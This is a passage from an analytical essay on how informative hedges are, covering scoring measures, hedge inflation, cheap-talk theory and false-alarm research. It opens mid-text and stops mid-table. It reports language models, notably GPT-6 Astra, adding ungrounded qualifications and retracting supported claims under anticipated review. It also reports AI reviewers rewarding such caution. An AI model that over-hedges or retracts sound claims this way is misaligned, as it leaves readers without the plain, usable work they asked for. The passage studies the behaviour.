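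In Sadi and colleagues' data, the resolution of the hedges is 0.008, against an uncertainty of 0.247. Reliability is harder to measure, because "I think" doesn't include a number to compare with the outcomes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) faced this problem with a model's hedge words, so it reported only whether the levels of hedging were in the right order.

One way round the problem is to score a reader instead of the speaker. Suppose a reader gives unhedged answers a 90% chance of being right and hedged ones 50%, when the true figures in the study were 60% and 36%. This reader's reliability error is 0.079, about ten times the resolution, and their Brier score is 0.318. A reader who ignored the wording and used the base rate would do better, at 0.247. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution is greater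 than its reliability error. Nearly all of this reader's reliability error comes from trusting the unhedged answers too much, which a better understanding of the hedges wouldn't fix.

Resolution and mutual information are closely related. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that the same split works for any strictly proper score, meaning one where a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their real probability. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the resolution term is the mutual information. As expected, the two measures give similar results for the models' hedges, which remove 2.4% of the uncertainty in bits and 3.2% on the Brier scale. Neither measure penalizes miscalibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that someone who is completely confident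 and wrong in every case earns the highest possible resolution.

### Ranking answers with AUROC

AI researchers most often score hedging by AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Applied to hedges, you draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random and bet that the hedged one is wrong, tossing a coin if the wording doesn't distinguish them. AUROC is how often you would win.

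If we pair a wrong answer with a right one at the rates in Sadi and colleagues' study, only the wrong answer has a hedge in 22% of pairs, and only the right answer has one in 8%. In the other 70%, both answers have a hedge or neither does. Adding half of those ties to the 22% gives 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 because they used all three levels of wording. The lower figure implies that words like "definitely" were slightly more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but only about 11 wrong answers contained such words.

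A hedge can have a low AUROC even when there is strong statistical evidence that it is associated with errors. Sadi and colleagues found that the difference in hedge rates was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0002). The same problem occurs in genetics. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* describes a genetic marker that detects 80% of disease cases and has an odds ratio of 10, yet its AUROC is only 0.76. That odds ratio is the odds of disease with the marker divided by the odds without it. The corresponding ratio for hedges and errors is only about 2.6.

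*MRI-Eval* (2026) found that hedging predicted errors about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50) in 5,460 answers that four models wrote about MRI physics and scanner operation. Other features of the text may predict errors better. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct, which scored 0.86. Removing words such as "maybe" and "I think" from the answers barely changed its score.

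AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model could inflate all its confidence figures by the same amount and keep the same score. AUROC is therefore convenient for hedges, which can be ranked without being given numbers, but it doesn't measure how likely a hedged answer is to be wrong.

When each answer is either hedged or not, AUROC reflects only the gap between the hedge rates for wrong and right answers. A model that hedged 13.7% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones would have almost the same gap as the models in the study, and so the same AUROC of 0.57. But with 44% of answers wrong, about 99% of its hedged answers would be wrong, and its hedges would carry three times as many bits as those of the models in the study. Anyone who reports an AUROC for hedging should therefore also report both hedge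 rates.

### Whether to check the answer

None of these measures accounts for what the reader stands to lose. Benish notes that learning that a patient with a 50% chance of survival has died conveys one bit, the same as learning that a coin landed heads. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, Good and Card proposed mutual information in 1971 as a "quasi-utility", a stand-in for cases where the real gains and losses are too hard to estimate. If a reader can estimate them, it is better to use them directly.

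Weather forecasters have a simple model for this, which *GenCast* (2023) traces to work in 1952. A user can pay a cost *C* for protection against an event or risk a loss *L* if it happens. The user should pay if the probability of the event is greater than *C*/*L* (*Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts*, 2020). For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the event is an error and the protection is checking the answer.

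Suppose that relying on a wrong answer costs $10 and that checking an answer always reveals any error and prevents the loss. With the error rates from Sadi and colleagues' study, the best policies are as follows.

| Cost of a check | Best policy without hedges | Average cost per answer | Best policy with hedges | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Check everything | $2.00 | Check everything | $2.00 |
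| $5 | Check nothing | $4.43 | Check only hedged answers | $4.19 |
| $7 | Check nothing | $4.43 | Check nothing | $4.43 |

A hedge affects the decision to check an answer only if a check costs between about $4.02 and $6.40. If a check costs $2, every answer is worth checking, because even an unhedged one has a 40% chance of being wrong, while at $7 even a hedged answer isn't worth checking. The hedge saves the most, 34 cents per answer, when a check costs $4.43. This matches a general rule in *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) that a forecast is worth most to a user whose ratio of cost to loss (*C*/*L*) equals the base rate.

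When a check costs $5, a perfect marker would save $2.22 per answer, and the models' hedges save about 11% of that. The hedges save nothing when a check costs $2 or $7, though they carry 0.023 bits of information at all three prices.

More finely graded warnings can help a wider range of people. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single yes-or-no forecast of extreme weather a day ahead was useful only to people whose cost-loss ratio (*C*/*L*) was between about 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, which derives probabilities from many forecasts, was useful from 0.01 to 0.89. A chatbot that distinguishes "almost certainly" from "probably" and "possibly" could in principle also help more people, provided the claims it marks with each term differ in how often they are right.

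But more bits don't always mean better decisions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example with two systems for classifying blood cells, and the same example works for two chatbots that are each right half the time. Chatbot A marks one sixth of its answers "certain", and these are always right. It marks another sixth "wild guess", and these are always wrong. It marks the rest "maybe", and half of those are right. Chatbot B uses only two markers, equally often, and is right 79% of the time with one and 21% with the other. The two chatbots are equally well calibrated if readers know these rates, and both have a resolution of 1/12. A's markers carry more information, at 0.33 bits against B's 0.26. The average costs per answer, again with a $10 loss for each error, are as follows.

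| Cost of a check | No markers | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.08 | $2.31 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.17 | $3.56 |

A is better when checks are cheap, because readers can safely skip them on its "certain" answers. B is better when a check costs $5, because the reader should then check any answer that is more likely wrong than right. Readers can identify those answers from B's markers, but they can't do so for the two thirds of answers that A marks "maybe".

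Subramani and colleagues build the stakes of a task into a single score. It measures how well a reader would do by trusting only answers above a confidence threshold, which is higher for riskier tasks, and it can be averaged over all thresholds. The score runs from 0, for a signal that leads the reader to the wrong choice every time, to 1, for a perfect signal. Averaged this way, a model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.75, even though its confidence doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Any reported score therefore needs to be shown next to the score of a model that gives every answer the same confidence.

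One speaker's hedges are at least as good as another's for every possible decision only if randomly blurring the first speaker's hedges can reproduce the second's, with the same error rates. This strict condition is known as Blackwell's criterion. Bröcker shows that when it holds, the first speaker also has at least as much resolution. A chatbot that replaced both "probably" and "possibly" with "maybe" would therefore have hedges no more useful than before for any decision. Neither chatbot A's hedges nor chatbot B's can be reproduced by blurring the other's, so which are more useful depends on how much effort it takes the reader to check a claim.

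## When hedging everything removes the signal

A speaker can also overuse a hedge until it no longer helps readers pick out the doubtful answers.

### Blanket hedging and hedge inflation

Blanket hedging means hedging all or nearly all statements, regardless of how likely each one is to be wrong. Hedge inflation is the gradual spread of hedges to statements that don't need them. It can end in blanket hedging, although a speaker can also hedge everything from the start.

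How much a speaker should hedge a statement depends on how sure they have reason to be. Outsiders can't see that directly, so they compare how often the speaker hedges right and wrong answers. Hedging a right answer can be appropriate, since most statements with a well-calibrated "probably" are true. Hedge inflation is measurable when the speaker hedges right answers more often than before, bringing that rate closer to the rate for wrong answers.

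Other words lose their value as signals in similar ways. In Aesop's fable, the shepherd boy lies about a wolf until nobody believes his warnings. Quillette's *The Boy Who Inflated the Concept of 'Wolf'* (2019) argues that inflating a concept damages trust in much the same way as lying. *Concept Inflation*, a blog post, attributes such inflation to borderline cases, where people choose whichever word makes them and their allies look good. It gives the example of the many places that claim to make the world's greatest hamburgers. People can inflate hedges without lying or even stretching a word's meaning, since they can truthfully say "I think" about things they know for certain.

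### A thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It hedges 150 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. Later versions also get 200 wrong and hedge 150 of those, but they hedge more of the right answers. The last column of the table shows how much information the hedging carries.

| Right answers hedged | All answers hedged | Share wrong, if hedged | Share wrong, if not hedged | Information value |
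|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 800 | 230 | 65% | 6% | 0.24 bits |
| 400 of 800 | 550 | 27% | 11% | 0.03 bits |
| 600 of 800 | 750 | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |

About two thirds of the original chatbot's hedged answers are wrong, so a hedge from it is a serious warning. As the chatbot hedges more of its right answers, its hedges carry less information. About seven eighths of that information is gone by the time it hedges half its right answers.

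The hedges stop carrying information while the chatbot still states a quarter of its answers plainly. At that point it hedges 75% of its wrong answers and 75% of its right ones, so hedged and plain answers are equally likely to be wrong. A reader who relied on the 250 plain answers would do no better than one who picked 250 at random. The overall amount of hedging therefore doesn't show whether the hedges are informative. If a chatbot hedged only 5% of its answers but chose them at random, those hedges would carry no information either.

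Hedging even more right answers would restore some of the information, but plain answers would then be more likely to be wrong than hedged ones. If the chatbot hedged all 800 right answers and still only 150 of the wrong ones, the information value would be 0.12 bits, because all 50 plain answers would be wrong. Few readers would guess that a plain answer was a sign of error.

More hedging isn't always inflation. If the original chatbot hedged all 200 of its wrong answers instead of 150, the information value would double to 0.48 bits. If it hedged only 100 wrong answers and 20 right ones, a hedged answer would be wrong 83% of the time, but the information value would fall to 0.19 bits because half the wrong answers would be unhedged.

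When a chatbot hedges every answer, its hedges carry zero bits of information for a reader who already knows that 20% of the answers are wrong. A newcomer who expects only 5% to be wrong can still learn something from them. If the newcomer learned the true rate from the constant hedging, their average surprise at whether answers were right would fall by about 0.20 bits per answer, nearly as much as an informed reader gains from the original chatbot's selective hedges.

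The lesson could also save the newcomer money. If a wrong answer costs $10 and a check costs $1, the newcomer expects to lose 50 cents by relying on an answer, so they don't check. The real expected loss is $2, so checking every answer would save them an average of $1 per answer. Constant hedging can therefore be useful where trust is too high. But readers learn this lesson only once, and a single notice with the error rate would inform them more precisely. Constant hedging may also make readers who started with the right amount of trust too doubtful, and it gives nobody a reason to doubt one answer more than another.

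### From lost contrast to stronger words

The usual case against overusing hedges has four steps:

1. A hedge informs the reader only by contrast with statements that lack it.
2. Indiscriminate hedging removes the contrast.
3. Readers learn to discount the hedge.
4. Speakers with real doubts then need stronger words.

The claim about contrast follows from Bayes' rule. If a speaker hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, a hedge doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. In *Conflict, cheap talk, and Jespersen's cycle*, a study of how negation changed in English, Ahern and Clark (2017) likewise argue that any form of words speakers use in all circumstances can't change what a hearer already expects.

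A chatbot that hedges every answer can still be informative if the answers it marks "possibly" are wrong more often than those it marks "almost certainly". Hedging everything removes all the information only if the strength of the hedges is unrelated to the chance of error.

Hedging that looks indiscriminate may follow a pattern unrelated to doubt. A chatbot might hedge whenever it corrects a user, out of courtesy, or whenever the subject is medicine, to limit its maker's liability. Such hedges serve a purpose even if they don't indicate whether the answer is right, but they cause trouble when the same words are also used to express doubt. Suppose that 320 of the 400 hedges on right answers in the table's middle row are courtesies. Readers can't tell them from the 80 that express doubt, and the information value is 0.03 bits. If the chatbot used different phrases for courtesy, readers could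 disregard those and recover at least the original 0.24 bits.

Cautions added for legal protection are also less effective when they are constant. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites a review which found that designers must use spoken warnings sparingly, or users become annoyed and ignore them. A disclaimer on every answer might therefore meet a legal need without making users more careful.

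### When the speaker wants more caution than the facts warrant

Economists have studied how messages lose their meaning in work on "cheap talk", which is talk that affects people's gains and losses only through what the listener does in response. Hedges fit this definition, since "probably" takes no more effort to write than "certainly".

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. If she wants only a job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the general rule that no message can be informative if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. If a company wanted every user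 to see a doctor, however good its chatbot's answer, users would learn nothing about a particular answer from the chatbot's cautions.

Most speakers and readers have interests that partly agree. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that in such cases the sender effectively reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer their interests are, the better the receiver does under the most informative arrangement.

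A simple version of their model produces hedge inflation. Suppose an answer's chance of being wrong is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The reader wants their doubt about each answer to equal that chance. The speaker wants the reader's doubt to be higher by an amount *b*, perhaps because people blame speakers more for confident errors than for needless caution. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the reader's actual doubt and the level that party wants.

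If the speaker can only hedge or not hedge, they will hedge when the chance of error is above some cutoff *c*. The reader works this out and responds to a plain statement with a doubt of *c*/2, the average for that range, and to a hedge with (1 + *c*)/2. At the cutoff, hedging and not hedging must suit the speaker equally well, so their preferred level of doubt, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the reader's two responses:

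*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*

| Extra doubt the speaker wants (*b*) | Answers hedged | Reader's doubt after a plain statement | Reader's doubt after a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 5% | 55% |
| 0.25 or more | 100% | – | 50% |

A speaker who wants readers to be 20 percentage points more doubtful than the facts warrant ends up hedging nine answers in ten. The reader allows for this by taking each hedge less seriously. The reader's average doubt is 50% in every row, so the extra caution doesn't make the reader more doubtful on average. It only makes it harder for the reader to tell which answers to doubt.

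A speaker with more than two options can make finer distinctions, but only if *b* is small. In this model, the number of levels *N* has to satisfy 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. The speaker can use up to five levels of doubt when *b* is 0.02, as many as in Kent's table, but only two when *b* is 0.1.

Hedges can become meaningless even if the speaker and the reader want the same thing. If the reader ignores all hedges, the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully, and if the speaker chooses them carelessly, the reader is right to ignore them, so neither can do better by changing alone. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin explain that every cheap-talk game has one. It would explain how worthless hedging could persist even when everyone would prefer informative hedges.

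But Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd to predict babbling when people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. Listeners start from a word's usual meaning, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also gives mathematical arguments that favour informative equilibria. In its model, under a standard condition, players who keep choosing the best response to each other's strategies settle on one such equilibrium.

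The theory therefore shows that indiscriminate hedging can sustain itself, but not that it is inevitable. It also assumes that readers know how far the speaker exaggerates, and Farrell and Rabin note that real people lie less and question each other less than game theory suggests they should. A reader who takes inflated hedges at face value will be too doubtful, so it matters whether people learn to discount warnings.

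### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The closest evidence comes from research on false alarms. A hedge on a right answer is a little like a tornado warning with no tornado. People may trust warnings less after false alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

Warnings can be useful even when most of them are false alarms. In the middle row of the table of 1,000 answers, 73% of the hedges are on right answers, and about three quarters of US tornado warnings are also false alarms, but the tornado warnings are much more informative. A tornado in any given place is normally very unlikely, so a one-in-four chance is a huge increase, while the chatbot's hedge raises the chance of error only from 20% to 27%. It is therefore a mistake to ignore tornado warnings because most are false, but readers lose very little by ignoring the chatbot's hedges.

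Animals can quickly learn to discount an alarm. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, researchers played eight alarm calls to wild magpies in Western Australia. When no snake was present, the share of time the birds spent on the lookout fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the last. When a snake was present, it fell from 72% to 56%, which was not a reliable difference. Most people who use chatbots can't check a hedged answer as easily as the magpies could look for a snake.

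The effect on people was weaker in a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the set-up. The 354 students played the role of a company that keeps roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students received advice from a computer aid. In one group, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%). The second group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions.

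LeClerc and Joslyn described this effect as moderate. They also found that reducing the false alarm rate slightly below the usual level made no significant difference, and that very low and very high rates both led to worse decisions. Telling students the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

Experiments with machine alarms also give mixed results. Designers often set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that they miss nothing. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which operators who experience many false alarms respond more slowly and less often. But in one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. That paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally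 often despite different false alarm rates. In another study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from tornado deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm ratio (the share of its warnings that were false) was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more expected injuries. This evidence is indirect because the data don't show whether the victims ignored a warning.

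For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. For each additional percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a person took any protective action fell by about 2%, and the odds that they took shelter by about 5%. But the relationship was weak. The simple correlation between the ratio and sheltering was about −0.2, so the ratio accounted for about 4% of the variation in who took shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged caution, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part.

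In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys and found that a county's false alarm ratio for tornado warnings didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

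In both studies, people had little idea how often warnings were false. About 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Lim and colleagues also found that people overestimated the warnings' accuracy. If people misjudge sirens this badly, they may do even worse with a chatbot's hedges, because they remember sirens and soon see whether the warning was right, while many readers never find out whether a hedged answer was correct.

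Hedges have another advantage over alarms. "This is possibly wrong" isn't a failed prediction if the answer turns out to be right. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* says that people stop complying with volcano alerts fastest when they see them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* tested forecasts in a game and found that probabilities persuaded more people to take precautions than flat recommendations, whose false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. An occasional unnecessary hedge should therefore do less damage than an occasional false alarm.

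Together, these studies make it plausible that readers would discount overused hedges, but not that they would do so quickly or by the right amount. Readers would need to see which answers were wrong, and even then the effect might be small. Experiments on how people respond to chatbots' own hedges are better evidence.

Warning less often also has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning, which makes them more likely to miss tornadoes and leaves residents less time to take cover. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), cited by Lim and colleagues, linked both missed tornadoes and false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service. Simply making a chatbot hedge less would involve the same trade-off,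 since some of the hedges it dropped would be on wrong answers.

### Do speakers turn to stronger hedges?

If readers no longer take "probably" as a warning, a writer with serious doubts might switch to "I'm really not sure", until that phrase loses its force too. The evidence that the stronger phrase would also weaken is thin, and the best of it concerns words for "not" rather than hedges.

In Old English, people negated a sentence with "ne", as in "ic ne secge" ("I don't say"). Adding "not" after the verb was at first emphatic, somewhat like "not at all" today. Speakers used the emphatic form more and more until it became the ordinary negation. Ahern and Clark explain this with a cheap-talk model in which speakers want more attention than their evidence deserves, and so use the emphatic form with weaker and weaker evidence.

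They fitted the model to 5,475 negative statements written between 1100 and 1500. A version in which speakers exaggerate fitted the data far better than one in which they don't. In the fitted model, the information carried by the emphatic form rose until about 1150 and had almost disappeared by 1400. This loss is an inference, because the medieval texts show how often writers used each form but not how strong the evidence behind each sentence was.

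Ahern and Clark also describe a longer sequence in Greek, where the emphatic negation of one period repeatedly became the plain negation of the next. This kind of escalation does happen in language, but hedging differs from emphasis because it lowers the certainty a speaker claims instead of raising it. Strong hedges may also be less prone to overuse than emphatic words. A chatbot that wrote "I'm really not sure" in every answer would look useless, and its makers would have a reason to stop it.

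Kent's ban on phrases such as "serious possibility" hints that analysts felt a need to strengthen "possible", but it doesn't show that they did so because the word alone had become less informative. To establish that kind of escalation, researchers would have to follow the same speakers, or successive versions of a model, over time and find that weaker hedges lost information before stronger ones became more common on doubtful answers.

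In the same model, Ahern and Clark show that when speakers use one form for everything, a new form can restore the signal, because speakers with strong evidence and their hearers both benefit from having a way to mark it. A rare hedge could do the same for doubt. Suppose the chatbot that hedges 75% of both its right and its wrong answers replaces some of those hedges with "I'm really not sure", using the new phrase on 60 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Three quarters of the answers with that phrase are then wrong, and the chatbot's wording carries about 0.10 bits of information, up from zero, even though its other hedges are as common as ever among the remaining answers.

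A rare phrase stays informative only as long as the speaker reserves it for real doubt. If the chatbot started using "I'm really not sure" on 240 right answers instead of 20, the phrase would appear on 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It would again carry no information about whether an answer was right, and the chatbot would need another phrase to express doubt.

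## Why analysts and models hedge too much or too little

How much a speaker hedges depends partly on what happens when they are wrong. Readers blame analysts and forecasters for their mistakes, while developers shape language models with test scores and ratings. Either pressure can make a speaker hedge more or less than the reader needs.

### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

Suppose a speaker thinks a statement has a chance *e* of being wrong. If they state it plainly and it is wrong, they get an amount of blame *M* for a confident miss. If they hedge it and it is right, they get an amount *F* for needless caution. Hedging brings less blame on average when *eM* is greater than (1 − *e*)*F*, which works out as:

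*e* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

A speaker can be blamed for stating something confidently that turns out wrong, or for hedging something that turns out right. If both mistakes bring equal blame, a speaker who wants to minimize blame should hedge any claim that is more likely wrong than right. If a confident error brings nine times as much blame as a needless hedge, they should hedge any claim with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. That threshold rises to 90% if the needless hedge brings nine times as much blame.

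A low cutoff for voicing doubt can be appropriate. A pharmacist, for example, should mention even small doubts when a mistake could kill someone. Speakers hedge too much when people blame them for misses more than the resulting harm justifies, and too little when people blame them for caution more than its harm justifies.

Critics blame intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, often in turn. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers called this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). US agencies were blamed for missing the attacks of September 2001, and then for a false alarm over Iraqi weapons. An agency that only tries to avoid repeating its last mistake will move its cutoff for raising an alarm back and forth. It will sound more cautious or more confident, but it won't get better at telling real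 threats from imagined ones.

### The wet bias in rain forecasts

Commercial weather forecasters have tended to overstate the chance of rain, a tendency called the wet bias. Nate Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Some local television forecasts were worse. When forecasters in Kansas City gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. The government's National Weather Service, which doesn't need to please viewers, was much better calibrated.

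Silver's explanation is that people notice one mistake more than the other. They curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treat an unexpectedly sunny day as a bonus. In the formula above, *M* is large and *F* is close to zero, so forecasters benefit from hedging any forecast of dry weather.

Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10% will carry it needlessly on most days with a 20% forecast, unless they have learned that a 20% forecast means a 5% chance.

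According to Silver, the Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because customers found it indecisive, so its forecasters moved the figure to 40% or 60%. Viewers could therefore make forecasters more cautious about rain but less willing to admit that they didn't know.

### Wording that nobody can score

Vague wording lets a forecaster escape blame whether or not the event happens. Tetlock and Dan Gardner (2015) point out in *Superforecasting* that people judge a forecast by which side of 50% it was on. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, many people conclude that the forecaster was wrong, although it should stay dry on three in ten such days. "A fair chance of rain" is safer because people can take it to have meant well over 50% if it rains and well under 50% if it doesn't.

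A forecast with no hedge can also be impossible to score. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share. Tetlock and Gardner note that he didn't define "significant" or specify the market, so the forecast can't be scored, even though it sounds badly wrong. The choice of market matters because Apple's share of all mobile phones sold worldwide was far smaller than its share of American smartphones.

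An analyst who expects blame whatever happens has good reason to prefer "may well" to "70%". Kent suspected something similar of the colleagues he called "poets" when he described their loose phrases as fudging.

### What recent GPT models add under criticism

Language models can also write as if they expected blame. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked the models to revise each one to withstand peer review. The models saw only the paragraph and a note of where it appeared in the paper.

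The researchers counted ungrounded qualifications, which restrict or question a claim without support in the writer's source material. Some deny that the results establish a conclusion ("these gains do not by themselves establish that..."). Others raise a limitation or a missing check that the source doesn't mention, or confine a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled every sentence without knowing who had written it. To test it, the researchers planted 441 sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. It identified 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and grounded limitations. A second coder agreed with it on 97% of sentences, but agreement corrected for chance was lower (κ = 0.66) because most sentences contain no such qualification.

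The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The table shows the models' rates and the share of the authors' claims that each model softened or retracted when revising for peer review.

| Model | Per 100 words, asked only to polish | Per 100 words, asked to withstand peer review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
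| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added about one ungrounded qualification every 106 words, compared with one every 2,500 words in the originals. When it was asked only to polish, its rate was no higher than in the originals, so the rate depends on the request.

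Liao and colleagues then varied the request. The models added the most qualifications when asked to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. They added far fewer when asked to maximise the paper's chance of acceptance, although the stakes were the same. When the prompt asked GPT-6 Astra only for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, it still added 0.61 qualifications per 100 words, about 80% of its rate when the researchers reran the peer-review request. Any request to check the claims seems to make models add qualifications, and the prospect of criticism strengthens the effect.

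Actual criticism had a larger effect. In another test, each model reviewed the paragraph and then revised it to answer its own review. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25% of the original claims and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers, using rewrites that answered likely reviewer concerns. Both judged 18 changes to be retractions, and none of these affected a claim that both considered supported. They agreed that 13 of the 18 were warranted and one was unnecessary. Both students also judged 36 of 60 added qualifications from three models to be redundant, meaning that a careful reader would learn nothing new from them, and 16 to be warranted. GPT-6 Astra's retractions therefore gave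 readers information about which claims were weak, but most of the added qualifications were closer to hedge inflation.

AI reviewers rewarded redundant caution. Two models that scored paragraphs out of 10 gave GPT-6 Astra's defensive rewrites 1.22 points more than its polished ones. When the researchers removed only the ungrounded qualifications from four models' rewrites, the scores fell by 0.82 on average, although part of the drop may be due to the loss of other content. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read, and their rating of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5.

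Developers who trained models on scores like these would reward defensive writing. The study doesn't show that this happened, because the researchers could observe only the finished models.

### Project reports with 59 unneeded defences

A smaller study found similar additions in business writing. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short project drafts into reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The model's report added that delivering the technology alone wouldn't show that the project had met its objectives, though no one had claimed it would.

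The 25 reports gained 59 such defensive propositions, an average of more than two each. Chang compared several remedies, including a "harness" that splits the work among separate AI agents. One agent lists possible objections, another selects those a reader is likely to raise, and a third writes the report without seeing the rejected objections.

| Instruction or method | Defensive propositions added | Source claims kept |
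|---|---|---|
| Expand the draft | 59 | 80% |
| "Avoid defensive review" | 16 | 84% |
| "Avoid over-defensive writing" | 15 | 79% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 78% |
| Ignore doubts and claims that aren't in the draft | 1 | 96% |
| Harness with separate agents | 2 | 93% |

As a side effect, the plain ban on defensive writing produced reports with 51 unsupported facts, compared with 2 under direct expansion and none with the harness. Telling the writer which objections were unlikely also backfired. In one case, the writer answered an objection it had been told only 10% of readers would raise. Chang suggests that merely seeing an objection makes a model more likely to respond to it.

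The harness reduced defensive propositions by 97%, but a one-sentence instruction to ignore doubts from outside the draft did about as well. The harness may still be useful when a report should answer some objections, since the instruction would exclude those too.

These results are tentative. The test covered only 25 drafts, and a single language model judged what counted as defensive, and no human checked its judgments. The basic request also asked for a "rigorous" report, and Liao and colleagues' results suggest that such wording could encourage qualifications.

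### Performed hesitancy

Some cautious-sounding phrases don't identify any particular doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) calls them performed hesitancy. They include remarks that a subject is "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers", and phrases such as "from a certain perspective" when the perspective is never specified. Genuine markers limit a claim or point to evidence for it, as in "the replication failure probably reflects sampling variance" or "judging by the biopsy results".

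Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. Performed markers appeared about twice as often in the models' essays as in those of either human group.

| Writers | Genuine markers per 100 sentences | Performed markers per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28 | 5.7 |
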